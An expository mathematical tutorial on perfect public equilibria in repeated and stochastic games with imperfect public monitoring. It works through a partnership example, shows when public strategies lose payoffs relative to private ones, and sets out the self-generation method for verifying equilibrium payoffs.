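# Perfect public equilibria in repeated and stochastic games: how to find the payoffs that long-run players can sustain

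## Repeated games with public signals: the setting and the question

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players play the same one-period game, called the stage game, over and over, and each cares about the whole stream of payoffs. Under imperfect public monitoring, the players do not see one another's actions, but at the end of each period they all see the same public signal, an outcome whose probabilities depend on everyone's actions. In the standard example, firms in a cartel choose their outputs privately and then see the market price. A low price may mean that a firm overproduced, or only that demand was weak.

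Repetition matters because players can reward or punish one another by making tomorrow's actions depend on today's signal. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6* of an MIT graduate course, gives three conditions under which this can support more than the one-shot equilibrium: the players are patient enough to care about the future, the signal carries enough information about actions, and the players would actually carry out the rewards and punishments. The question is which long-run average payoffs players can sustain under these conditions. Most of the theory's answers concern perfect public equilibria (PPE), in which everyone acts on the public record alone.

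### Payoffs, discounting and a partnership

The stage game has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions. A list a with one action for each player is an action profile, and player i's expected payoff from it is u_i(a). Nature then draws a signal y from a finite set with probability π(y|a). Players discount the future by a common factor δ between 0 and 1, and player i's payoff in the repeated game is

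(1 − δ) [u_i(a₁) + δ u_i(a₂) + δ² u_i(a₃) + …],

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the profiles in successive periods. Multiplying by 1 − δ makes the weights add up to one, so a player who receives 2 in every period has a repeated-game payoff of 2, and both games have payoffs in the same units. The formula also splits in a convenient way. It equals 1 − δ times today's payoff plus δ times the continuation payoff, which is the same discounted average computed from tomorrow on. At δ = 0.9 today counts for a tenth of the total.

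The running example is a small partnership game. Two partners each choose whether to work or shirk, and their joint project then turns out well or badly. *Private Strategy and Efficiency* (Obara, 2000) traces repeated partnerships with only two signals to work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin in 1986. Each cell below gives the expected payoffs of partners 1 and 2, followed by the probability of the good signal.

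| | Partner 2 works | Partner 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 works** | 2, 2 (good: 0.9) | −1, 3 (good: 0.6) |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 3, −1 (good: 0.6) | 0, 0 (good: 0.3) |

Shirking raises a partner's payoff by 1, whatever the other partner does, and lowers the other's payoff by 3. When the game is played once, its only Nash equilibrium is for both to shirk.

The payoffs in the table are averages. What a partner actually receives in a period depends only on her own action and the public signal, so she learns nothing from her payoff that she doesn't already know. If she received the payoffs in the table directly, a partner who worked and got −1 instead of 2 would know that the other had shirked. Mailath (2005) gives the general formulas for this game in *Repeated Games*. With the probabilities above, a partner who worked receives 3 after a good signal and −7 after a bad one, and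 a partner who shirked receives 7 or −3. If both work, the average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2, the value in the table.

Comparisons of signals of different quality usually hold the table of expected payoffs fixed and vary the signal probabilities. Wolitzky points out that this also changes the realised payoffs, which is easy to miss. If the chance of a good signal when both work fell from 0.9 to 0.8, a working partner would have to receive 5 after a good signal and −10 after a bad one for the expected payoffs to stay the same.

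### Which payoffs are candidates at all

A payoff vector is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs from the action profiles, whether or not the players have an incentive to choose those actions. In the partnership, these averages fill the quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (3, −1), (2, 2) and (−1, 3).

Incentives put a floor under what each player can get. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her when she responds as well as she can:

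min over the others' actions of [max over i's own actions of u_i].

The other players may randomise independently when they hold a player to her minmax payoff. No PPE can give her less than this, because she can work out from the public history which randomised actions the others are about to use and play a best response in every period. In the partnership, each partner's minmax payoff is 0, because the worst the other partner can do is shirk, and the best response is to shirk as well.

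The feasible and individually rational set is the part of the feasible set where both partners get at least zero. Its corners are (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). The corner (8/3, 0) comes from putting weight 1/3 on both working and 2/3 on partner 2 working alone: partner 1 averages 2/3 + 2 = 8/3, and partner 2 averages 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. Every PPE payoff pair lies in this set, but it is much harder to determine whether PPE can achieve every payoff pair in it. Obara reports as well known that in partnerships with two signals, PPE payoffs stay at least a fixed distance away from the efficient frontier.

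### Private memories and the loss of recursion

After t periods, the public history is the list of t signals. A player's private history consists of the public history and her own past actions, which nobody else saw. After ten periods, the partnership has 1,024 possible public histories and over a million possible private histories for each partner. In general, a strategy assigns an action, possibly a randomised one, to every private history. The usual equilibrium requirement is sequential equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally after every private history, given beliefs about the others' past actions that are consistent with their strategies.

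When players can see each other's actions, play after any history of a subgame-perfect equilibrium is itself a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the same repeated game. An analyst can therefore split the problem into the current period and the rest of the game, as in dynamic programming. With noisy signals this property can fail, even though everyone sees the same signal, because each player also remembers their own past actions, which the others did not see.

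Suppose each partner tosses a fair coin in the first period to decide whether to work, and the signal comes out bad. A partner who worked knows that a bad signal has probability 0.1 if the other worked too and 0.4 if the other shirked, so she concludes that the other worked with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. For a partner who shirked, the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, so she concludes that the other worked with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or about 0.36. Now suppose each partner's later conduct depends on what he or she did in the first period. Each then best-responds to a lottery over the other's possible plans, and that lottery depends on the partner's own first-period action. The two plans actually in force need not be best responses to each other, so play from the second period on need not be an equilibrium of the game that begins there. The analyst also cannot attach one vector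 of continuation payoffs to the bad signal, because the payoff each partner expects depends on an action that the other never saw.

Public strategies remove the difficulty. A strategy is public if it depends only on the public history, so two private histories with the same signals lead to the same action. A perfect public equilibrium is a profile of public strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every public history onward. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, explain why this requirement makes sense even though hidden actions leave the game without proper subgames. If the other players use public strategies, a player's beliefs about their past actions are irrelevant, because their future play depends only on the public history.

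The definition allows a player to deviate to a strategy that uses her own past actions, but she never gains by doing so, because she always has a public best response when the others play public strategies. Every PPE is therefore also a sequential equilibrium, and when the signal reveals all actions, PPE and subgame-perfect equilibrium coincide, as Levin (2006) notes in *Repeated Games II*. Some sequential equilibria are not PPE, however, and Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players can sometimes do better with private strategies. Whether and how much the restriction to public strategies lowers payoffs therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

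Players cannot use this remedy if they receive separate private signals, as when each firm in a cartel sees only its own sales. Kandori (2008), in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains that each player must then infer the others' plans, which depend on signals she cannot see, and that these inferences soon become complicated even when the strategies are simple.

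### Why the object is a set of payoffs

Public strategies restore the recursive structure. After any public history, the players face the same infinite game as at the start, so the set of PPE payoff vectors, E(δ), is the same at every date. Each vector in E(δ) is a weighted average of today's payoffs and continuation payoffs that also belong to E(δ). Although the set stays the same, the payoff vector in a given equilibrium generally changes from period to period, because continuation payoffs depend on the signals.

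Looking at one equilibrium at a time can also mislead. Under grim trigger, both partners work until the first bad signal and then shirk forever. The payoff v solves v = 2(1 − δ) + 0.9δv, so v = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.9δ), and neither partner gains by shirking early as long as δ is at least 2/3. Each partner gets about 1.67 at δ = 2/3, but only 1.05 at δ = 0.9 and 0.18 at δ = 0.99, because a bad signal is bound to come and more patient partners give more weight to the periods of shirking after it. These low payoffs at high δ are due to the strategy, not to patience itself. If the players can also condition on a public random draw, E(δ) never shrinks as δ rises.

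We also need the set of equilibrium payoffs to show that a payoff cannot be sustained. The claim that two firms cannot sustain the monopoly profit is about every equilibrium, so a list of strategies that fail does not prove it.

The set includes bad equilibria as well as good ones (both partners shirking forever is always a PPE, with payoffs of 0), and it doesn't show which of them people will play. Mailath adds that the emphasis on payoffs has drawn attention away from the behaviour behind them. For example, in a partnership like this one, where a shirker is more likely to see a good signal if the other partner worked, grim trigger stops being a Nash equilibrium once the partners see even slightly different versions of the signal, provided every combination of signals is possible.

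### Games with a state

Many relationships change over time as demand shifts, firms gain know-how or capital builds up. A stochastic game represents these changes with a state that takes finitely many values and affects payoffs. In *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009), all players see the current state ω before they act. Nature then draws the signal y and the next state ω′ together, with a joint probability that depends only on the current state and actions. The next state can therefore be evidence about what players did, and *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) makes use of this. Public histories now record states as well as signals. The definition of PPE is unchanged, but each starting state has its own payoff set, and the recursion runs between these sets.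 Finding even one equilibrium is harder than in a repeated game, where players can always repeat a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, because today's actions may change tomorrow's game. However, an equilibrium in Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state, always exists.

### Where the theory comes from

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members see only a noisy price. The firms hold output down until the price falls below a threshold, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then start again. Their strategies form what is now called a PPE. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, moved the analysis from particular strategies to the set of equilibrium payoffs. They used sets in which each payoff can be supported by continuation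 payoffs from the same set. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, introduced the term PPE and gave conditions under which patient players can sustain essentially every feasible and individually rational payoff. Fudenberg and Levine, in a 1989 working paper published in 1994, gave a method for computing the limit of the equilibrium payoff set as players become patient, which also works when those conditions fail. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011) extended this method to games with states, and Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2011) proved a folk theorem for such games by following play until the state returns to its current value. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask which equilibria, including PPE, remain equilibria at every sufficiently high discount factor.

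Someone with a particular game to solve should first check whether restricting attention to public strategies loses any payoffs. The next steps are to verify payoffs at a fixed discount factor, compute the limit set for very patient players, and test whether it includes every individually rational payoff. Computing the limit set takes extra care when it has too few dimensions. If the game has a state, these steps must also account for transitions between states, and the analysis is harder when the starting state has a lasting effect or when players cannot see the state. For less patient players, the limit may be a poor approximation, and numerical methods are used instead. The last step is to judge whether a result about the patient limit applies to the real situation.

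## Checking whether public strategies lose any payoffs

Every PPE is a sequential equilibrium, so considering only public strategies can lose equilibrium payoffs but never add any. It loses none in three cases: when the signal reveals everyone's actions, when players never randomise and no signal can prove that someone deviated, and when the probability of each signal is a product of separate factors, one for each player. Outside these cases, players whose choices depend on their own past actions can sometimes earn much more than in any PPE.

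In the proofs below, h is a public history and b_i is the list of player i's own past actions. A general strategy σ_i specifies a possibly randomised action σ_i(h, b_i), while a public strategy does not depend on b_i. The proofs assume that b_i is all the private information player i has. If she could learn something from her realised payoff that her own action and the public signal don't reveal, she would have a private signal, and the results would no longer apply.

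### When the signal reveals the actions

If everyone sees the action profile at the end of each period, h contains b_i. A strategy that depends on both is then a function of h alone, so every strategy is public and, as Fudenberg and Levine note, so is every equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium and PPE then require the same thing after every h. This holds even if players can't see the probabilities with which the others chose their actions.

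### When nobody randomises

If players use pure strategies, anyone who knows player i's strategy and the past signals can work out what she was supposed to do. Her first action is fixed. Her strategy turns that action and the first signal into a second action, and so on. Call the resulting list b_i*(h), and define a public strategy by

σ̂_i(h) = σ_i(h, b_i*(h)).

Wolitzky describes this substitution period by period and then player by player. A player who follows σ_i always has b_i = b_i*(h), so σ_i and σ̂_i lead to the same actions, and therefore the same payoffs, whatever the others do.

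We still have to show that the new strategies form a PPE. Suppose the signals have full support, meaning every signal has positive probability after every action profile. Then any public history h can arise without a deviation. A player who has followed her strategy up to h believes that the others have followed theirs, so she expects them to continue as σ̂ prescribes after h. Her original continuation was optimal given this belief, and σ̂_i continues the same way. The continuation strategies are therefore best responses to one another after every public history.

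*Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, 2001) proves the result for games played twice and stresses that it needs full support. One of its examples shows why. Three players each choose c or d in each of two periods, and between the periods they learn only how many of them chose c. Player 3 always gains 9 by choosing d. The goal is for all three to choose c in the first period and then play the stage-game equilibrium (c, d, d). In a PPE, second-period play must be a stage-game equilibrium after every signal, and player 3's payoffs in those equilibria differ by less than 4, so no PPE can deter him from choosing d in the first period.

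A private strategy can deter player 3 from deviating. After learning that exactly two players chose c, players 1 and 2 each switch to their other action. Suppose player 3 has deviated. Player 1, who chose c, learns that two players chose c and believes that player 2 chose d. He therefore expects player 2 to switch to c, and his best response is d. Player 2 reasons in the same way about player 1. Both then choose d, which is bad enough for player 3 to deter him.

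The substitution turns this into a public rule under which players 1 and 2 both choose d after the number two. The new profile is still a Nash equilibrium of the two-period game, but it is not a PPE because (d, d, d) is not an equilibrium of the stage game. If every number has at least a small probability after every action profile, no pure-strategy sequential equilibrium has an outcome close to this one. But a similar equilibrium exists if players 1 and 2 choose c with probability 9/10 in the first period, and it still gives everyone more than any PPE does.

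*An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) computes payoffs for PPE in pure strategies. By the pure-strategy result, with full support these are also the payoffs of all pure-strategy sequential equilibria, but equilibria in which players randomise may have other payoffs.

### When each player has a separate part of the signal

Public strategies lose no payoffs if the monitoring has a product structure, even when players randomise. In Fudenberg and Levine's definition, the signal has a statistically independent component for each player, and each player's action affects only her own component. Observed actions are a special case in which each component is the player's action. Cavounidis and colleagues treat product structure as a special case of public monitoring, but it covers some common situations, such as when everyone sees a principal's payments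 and an agent's effort produces a noisy result.

The following proof is worked out from the definition, not taken from a published one. It needs only that the probability of each signal factors by player:

π(y|a) = f₁(y, a₁) × f₂(y, a₂) × … × f_n(y, a_n).

Consider the probability that the players choose the actions b = (b₁, …, b_n) and the signals turn out to be h. This is a product of the probabilities with which players chose their actions and the factors f_i. Collecting everything that involves player i in one term F_i gives

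Pr(h, b) = F₁(h, b₁) × F₂(h, b₂) × … × F_n(h, b_n).

Given h, the players' past actions are therefore independent of one another. The probability of b_i is q_i(b_i|h) = F_i(h, b_i) / Σ F_i(h, b_i′), where the sum runs over every list b_i′ that player i could have played. This probability depends on player i's strategy and on h, but not on what anyone else did. We can therefore average her strategy over the actions she may have taken:

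σ̂_i(h) = Σ q_i(b_i|h) σ_i(h, b_i).

Any other player who knows h and her own past actions predicts player i's next action with probabilities σ̂_i(h). Each player thus faces the same decision problem whether the others use their original strategies or the averaged ones, and payoffs don't change. The averaged strategies also form a PPE. After any public history h, player i's original continuation is a best response to the others for each b_i that has positive probability. Her averaged strategy gives the same payoff as a lottery over these continuations, so it is also a best response.

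This case doesn't need full support. If a history h has probability zero, the formula for q_i divides zero by zero. But beliefs in a sequential equilibrium are limits of beliefs under strategies that give every action positive probability. Past actions are independent given h under each of these strategies, so they are also independent in the limit, and the rest of the proof holds with the limiting beliefs.

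Suppose the two partners of the running example each toss a fair coin to decide whether to work. A separate public report on each partner is then good with probability 0.9 if that partner worked and 0.6 if not. If partner 2's report is bad, partner 1 believes that she worked with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, whether or not he worked. Suppose partner 2 plans to work again if she worked before, and not otherwise. To partner 1, this plan looks exactly the same as one in which she works with probability 0.2 after the bad report.

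The original partnership has a single joint signal. With two players, the factors exist exactly when, for each signal and any two actions of each player,

π(y|a₁, a₂) π(y|a₁′, a₂′) = π(y|a₁, a₂′) π(y|a₁′, a₂).

When we compare working with shirking for the bad signal, the left side of the condition is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and the right side is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The condition fails, so the partners' past actions are correlated given the signal.

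### How private memories can coordinate play

Mailath and colleagues use the following game to show what players can do with this kind of correlation. Two players play it twice, and each adds up their payoffs from the two periods.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r₁** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **r₂** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **r₃** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 1. If they could avoid the diagonal, where both get nothing, and play each of the other six cells with probability 1/6, each would expect 3/2. They can't do this in a PPE, because play in the second period must be a Nash equilibrium after every signal. Each player then expects 1 in the second period whatever happens in the first, so they play the Nash equilibrium in the first period too. Every PPE gives each player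 2 in total.

The public signal takes one of three values, each of which rules out three cells. The value y₁ rules out the diagonal, y₂ rules out the cells where player 2's action number is one above player 1's (counting 1 as one above 3), and y₃ rules out the remaining three cells. In each cell, the two values that don't rule it out are equally likely.

In the first period, each player chooses each action with probability 1/3. If they then see y₁, both repeat their actions. If player 1 chose r₁, he knows that player 2 chose s₂ or s₃, with equal probability, and will repeat that action. Repeating r₁ therefore gives player 1 an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/2 = 3/2, compared with 1/2 from r₂ and 1 from r₃. The same calculation works for his other actions and for player 2. After y₂, player 1 moves back by one action and player 2 moves forward by one, which shifts the cells ruled out by y₂ onto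 the diagonal. After y₃, they move in the opposite directions.

Each player expects 3/2 in the second period regardless of their first-period action, so neither gains by deviating from the Nash equilibrium in the first period. Each player's total payoff is 5/2 instead of 2. Averaging the players' second-period strategies, as in the product-structure proof, would eliminate this gain, because each player would then choose every action with probability 1/3 independently of the other. The strategies remain an equilibrium under small changes in the signal probabilities because each second-period action is strictly better than the alternatives.

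If the players saw one another's actions, they could get only 2 each, so hiding information makes both better off. Mailath and colleagues contrast this with Kandori's earlier result for PPE, where hiding information does not help the players. They also prove a limit on such coordination. After any signal that can occur in equilibrium, play in the last period must be a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, meaning that a mediator could draw an action profile at random and privately tell the players their parts, and each would want to comply.

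Even this limit disappears off the equilibrium path. In another of their examples, the only stage-game equilibrium pays 3 to each player, so the only PPE gives each player 6 over two periods. Yet in a private equilibrium the players earn 10 each in the first period and 3 each in the second. Player 1 could raise his first-period payoff from 10 to 11 by deviating. Player 2 randomises between two actions in the first period, and her second-period action depends on which one she chose and on the signal. If player 1 does not deviate, he expects each of her two second-period actions with probability one half, as in the stage-game equilibrium. If he deviates, the signal becomes perfectly correlated with her first action, and the same rule always leads her to the action that is worse for him, so she punishes him without knowing it. His second-period payoff then falls from 3 to 1, which outweighs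 his gain of 1 from deviating. The example is fragile, because after almost any small change to the payoffs and signal probabilities together, the PPE is the only sequential equilibrium.

### Private strategies in a long partnership

Private strategies can give much higher payoffs than public ones in infinitely repeated partnerships. For partnerships with two signals, Obara constructed a sequential equilibrium in private strategies that gives a higher payoff than the best symmetric PPE. He also found a sequence of partnership games in which the private equilibrium approaches the efficient outcome while the whole set of PPE payoffs shrinks to the one-shot Nash payoff. For repeated prisoners' dilemmas, Kandori and Obara use a two-state strategy. Each player's best strategy does not depend on the other's state, so neither has to work out what the other remembers.

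A variant of the running example shows how such a strategy can work (the numbers are not from either paper). Keep the payoffs, but let the good signal have probability 0.9 if both partners work, 0.8 if one works and 0.1 if neither does. When both are supposed to work, shirking raises the chance of a bad signal only from 0.1 to 0.2. To cancel the gain of 1 from shirking, a bad signal must lower a partner's future payoffs by 1/0.1 = 10, measured in today's payoffs. Even if both work, a bad signal comes a tenth of the time, so the threat lowers each partner's payoff by 1 on average. This leaves 2 − 1 = 1, the maximum under Wolitzky's formula when partners act alike after every public history and don't randomise.

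Other PPE do only slightly better. If partner i works with probability x_i, the method for computing the patient limit, explained later, bounds the partners' total payoff by the sum over both of

3x_i − (0.9 − 0.7x_i)/(0.7 − 0.6x_i).

Each term is largest at x_i ≈ 0.95, which gives a total of about 2.08. Profiles in which one partner shirks with certainty give at most 2, so no PPE gives a total above about 2.08 at any discount factor.

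The signal is much more informative to a partner who has just shirked. She sees a bad signal with probability 0.2 if the other worked and 0.9 if not. In a public strategy she cannot use this, because the punishment may not depend on whether she worked. In a private strategy each partner can shirk occasionally as a test and punish only if the test comes out badly:

- A cooperative partner works with probability 0.95. If she shirks and the signal is bad, she becomes punishing with probability ρ.
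- A punishing partner shirks, and after a good signal she becomes cooperative again with probability φ.

Let V_C be partner 1's payoff when partner 2 is cooperative and V_P his payoff when she is punishing. Against a cooperative partner 2, working pays 1.85 today and shirking pays 2.85. Working makes her turn punishing with probability 0.05 × 0.2ρ = 0.01ρ, and shirking raises this to 0.05 × 0.9ρ = 0.045ρ. Partner 1 is indifferent if

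δ(V_C − V_P) × 0.035ρ = 1 − δ.

At that point, the risk of punishment lowers his payoff by 0.01/0.035 = 2/7 even when he works, so V_C = 1.85 − 2/7 ≈ 1.56. While partner 2 is punishing him, he gets −1 from working and 0 from shirking, but working raises the chance of a good signal from 0.1 to 0.8. He is indifferent if δ(V_C − V_P) × 0.7φ = 1 − δ, which gives V_P = 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14. At δ = 0.96 the two conditions hold with ρ ≈ 0.84 and φ ≈ 0.04, and suitable probabilities exist for every δ above about 0.953.

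Partner 1 is indifferent in both of partner 2's states, so every strategy is a best response for him, including the one just described. The same holds for partner 2. If both start out cooperative, they earn about 3.13 in total, about 50% more than the best PPE could give. As δ approaches 1, they can test less often and each partner's payoff approaches 2 − 2/7 ≈ 1.71, so the loss from public strategies persists even when the partners are very patient.

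This method gains nothing with the running example's original probabilities. If a player's partner works, a bad signal has probability 0.1 when the player works and 0.4 when the player shirks, so the loss from mistaken punishments is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. If the partner shirks, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, and the loss rises to 0.4/0.3 = 4/3. The partner's shirking therefore makes the signal a worse test of whether the player worked. Other private strategies might still help.

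### How severely players can punish

With three or more players, private strategies can also lower the worst payoff that a player may have to accept. In a PPE she always gets at least her minmax payoff, because the others randomise independently given the public history. If the others use private strategies, their past actions may be correlated in a way that she can't see, and they can use these memories to correlate what they do next. She can then count only on her correlated minmax payoff:

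min over joint distributions of the others' actions of [max over i's own actions of u_i].

A player can always secure this much by playing a best response in each period to her belief about the others' joint action. Mailath and colleagues note that some repeated games therefore have sequential equilibrium payoffs below the usual minmax level.

In a simple example, players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails while player 3 guesses "both heads", "both tails" or "different". She gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong, and everyone sees all the choices afterwards. If players 1 and 2 randomise independently, they minimise her best payoff by each choosing heads with probability 2/3. The guesses "both heads" and "different" are then each right with probability 4/9, which is her minmax payoff. She would get only 1/3 if the three outcomes were equally likely, but players 1 and 2 cannot achieve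 this by randomising independently.

Now let players 1 and 2 also pick a number from 0, 1 and 2 in every period, with no effect on payoffs. The public signal shows only the difference between the numbers, modulo 3. Players 1 and 2 can each work out the other's number from the difference and their own. If they chose at random, player 3 still thinks that player 1's number is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. In the next period, players 1 and 2 both choose heads if player 1's number was 0, both choose tails if it was 1, and choose different sides if it was 2. Player 3 gets 1/3 from the second period on. If players 1 and 2 receive the same payoff whatever happens, this is a sequential equilibrium, and no PPE can give the same payoffs.

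There is no such gap with two players, because a single opponent has nobody to coordinate with. There is also no gap under a product structure, because every sequential equilibrium payoff is then also a PPE payoff.

### What patient players can lose

Suppose a folk theorem holds for PPE, so that patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector that gives each player more than the minmax payoff. (Later sections give rank conditions on signals that ensure this.) Sequential equilibrium payoffs are feasible and give each player at least the correlated minmax payoff. In the limit as players become patient, public strategies can therefore lose only payoff vectors that give some player a payoff between the correlated minmax and the ordinary minmax. With two players, these minmax payoffs are equal, so public strategies lose nothing in the limit.

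This argument does not cover a fixed discount factor, where private strategies may still reach more payoffs than public strategies do. It also does not apply when the folk theorem fails for PPE, as in the partnerships with two signals.

### Games with states

For stochastic games, Hörner and colleagues claim to characterise only a subset of the sequential equilibrium payoffs. The arguments below show when PPE give all of them. These arguments extend the proofs for repeated games and are not published theorems. They again assume that players have no private information except their own past actions. This assumption can still hold when payoffs depend on the current and next states, because everyone sees the states. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) mentions payoffs that depend only on these states and a player's own action.

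If signals reveal all actions, every strategy is still public. For pure strategies, the substitution works as before once the public history includes the states, because past states and signals determine what each player was supposed to do. Full support now requires that, in each state, the same pairs of signal and next state be possible under every action profile, although some pairs may be impossible under all of them. Many economic models violate this. For instance, if capital falls only when a firm fails to invest, lower capital proves that the firm deviated. The public version of a pure equilibrium may then call for actions that players would not carry out after such a transition.

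For randomised strategies, separate signals for each player are not enough, because the next state also carries information about actions. The proof needs the joint probability of the signal y and next state ω′ to factor in every current state ω:

p(y, ω′|ω, a) = f₁(y, ω′; ω, a₁) × … × f_n(y, ω′; ω, a_n).

The probability of past actions is then a product with one factor per player, as before, and the same averaging works. Suppose two partners have separate reports on their work, but their joint effort also determines the probability of high demand in the next period, which equals the probability of the good signal in the running example. After low demand, partner 1's belief about partner 2 depends on whether partner 1 himself worked, even though the reports alone have a product structure. The condition does hold if actions don't affect the transitions, or if each player's action affects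 only that player's own part of the state, independently of the others.

Hörner and colleagues give a two-player example that has no signals and satisfies this condition. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. The player who acts chooses between an action that gives both players a payoff of 1 and one that gives him 0 and the other player 3. His choice also affects whether the state changes. Since no one else's action affects the transition, the probabilities factor trivially. PPE therefore give all the sequential equilibrium payoffs in this game, at every discount factor.

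When a folk theorem holds, two patient players again lose no payoffs by using only public strategies. Player i's minmax payoff in each state is the value of a zero-sum stochastic game between her and her opponent. In each state she has a randomised action that secures this value whatever the opponent does, so he cannot use his private memories to push her payoff lower. With three or more players, the others can push her payoff lower by correlating their actions, as in a repeated game.

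### A checklist

1. Write down everything each player sees. If someone has private information beyond her own past actions, none of the equivalence results applies.
2. If the public signal reveals all actions, use PPE without any loss.
3. Otherwise, check whether the signal probabilities factor by player. For two players, compare the cross-products for every signal. For more players, do this for each pair while holding the others' actions fixed, which is enough if all the probabilities are positive. In a stochastic game, use the joint probabilities of the signal and the next state, separately for each current state. If they factor, PPE lose nothing.
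4. If the claim concerns only pure strategies, check that the same signals are possible after every action profile. In a stochastic game, check the pairs of signals and next states in each state.
5. If a folk theorem holds for PPE and the players are very patient, compare the ordinary and correlated minmax payoffs. If they are equal, or if there are only two players, nothing is lost in the limit.
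6. In all other cases, treat the PPE payoffs as a lower bound on what sequential equilibria can achieve. A proof that no PPE reaches a payoff does not show that the players can't reach it.

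## Verifying payoffs at a fixed discount factor

To show that a payoff vector is a PPE payoff, an analyst can find a bounded set of payoff vectors that contains it, and check that players can produce each vector in the set from some action profile today and continuation payoffs in the same set. Abreu and colleagues proved that every vector in such a set is an equilibrium payoff. This method is shorter than writing out strategies for every public history and checking each one for profitable deviations. They developed *it* in 1986 for symmetric equilibria of the Green–Porter cartel and extended it to asymmetric games in 1990.

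### Producing a payoff in one step

Fix δ and let W be a set of payoff vectors. A function w assigns to each signal y a vector w(y) in W, which lists the players' continuation payoffs after that signal. A possibly randomised action profile α is enforceable on W if some such w makes it a Nash equilibrium of today's game. For every player i and every action a_i, this requires

(1 − δ) u_i(α) + δ Σ π(y|α) w_i(y) ≥ (1 − δ) u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ π(y|a_i, α₋ᵢ) w_i(y),

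where α₋ᵢ is the other players' part of the profile and the sums run over signals. This condition is called incentive compatibility. If a player randomises, all the actions she uses must be equally good for her.

A payoff vector v is decomposable on W if the same α and w also satisfy

v = (1 − δ) u(α) + δ Σ π(y|α) w(y).

This second condition, called promise keeping, requires today's payoffs and the continuation payoffs to average to v if the players expect v. Levin compares the continuation payoffs w to the rewards an employer promises a worker. Unlike those rewards, the continuation payoffs are not enforced by a court, so they must themselves be equilibrium payoffs of the rest of the game.

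The operator B maps a set W to B(δ, W), the set of all payoff vectors that are decomposable on W. Enlarging W never removes a payoff vector from B(δ, W), because the old continuation payoffs are still available.

In the partnership at δ = 0.9, suppose each partner's continuation payoff is 5/3 after a good signal and 35/27, or about 1.30, after a bad one. If both work, each gets

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 5/3 + 0.1 × 35/27) = 5/3.

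A partner who shirks instead gets

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 5/3 + 0.4 × 35/27) = 5/3.

Neither partner gains by shirking, so (5/3, 5/3) is decomposable on any set that contains these two continuation vectors.

### Why self-generating sets contain only PPE payoffs

A set W is self-generating if every vector in W is decomposable on W, or in symbols W ⊂ B(δ, W). The theorem is that if W is bounded and self-generating, then B(δ, W), and therefore W, contains only PPE payoffs.

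To prove it, we take any v in B(δ, W) and choose an action profile and a function w that decompose it. The players use this profile in the first period. After signal y they should get w(y), which belongs to W and is therefore decomposable on W, so we can choose a profile and continuation payoffs for it in the same way. Repeating this step gives one action profile for each public history, which defines public strategies. We still need to show that these strategies yield v and that nobody gains by deviating.

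Applying promise keeping T times gives

v = expected discounted payoffs in the first T periods + δᵀ × the expected continuation vector after T periods.

Because W is bounded, the last term approaches zero as T grows, so v equals the payoff from playing the strategies. The same is true of the continuation payoffs after every public history.

Incentive compatibility rules out profitable one-shot deviations, in which a player changes her action after one history and then returns to her strategy. The one-shot deviation principle extends this to all deviations. Suppose that a longer deviation gains some ε > 0. Stage-game payoffs are bounded and discounted, so for a large enough T, whatever she does after T periods changes her payoff by less than ε/2, and she still gains if she returns to her strategy then. In the last period of this shorter deviation, by incentive compatibility, she loses nothing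 by using the prescribed action instead. The same then holds for the period before, and so on back to the start. She therefore loses nothing by dropping the whole deviation, which contradicts its positive gain. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, gives this argument for observed actions. It carries over to unobserved actions because, given the public history, a player's own past actions don't affect her prospects when the others use public strategies.

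A common mistake is to leave out the word "bounded", as Levin does in his statement of the theorem. In the partnership, the set of all pairs of numbers is self-generating, even though it contains (100, 100). To produce any pair v, let both partners shirk today and promise them v/δ after either signal. Today's payoffs are zero, so promise keeping holds, and shirking is optimal because the promise doesn't depend on the signal. The promises grow to v/δ², v/δ³ and so on, and the players never receive them. Ali avoids the problem by considering only sets of feasible payoffs, which are always bounded.

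### The largest self-generating set

The set of all PPE payoffs, E(δ), is itself self-generating. In any PPE, nobody gains by deviating in the first period, and the continuation payoffs are themselves PPE payoffs. Together with the first-period profile, they therefore decompose the equilibrium's payoff on E(δ). Since E(δ) is also bounded, the theorem gives

E(δ) ⊂ B(δ, E(δ)) ⊂ E(δ),

so the two sets are equal. Every other bounded self-generating set lies inside E(δ), which makes E(δ) the largest.

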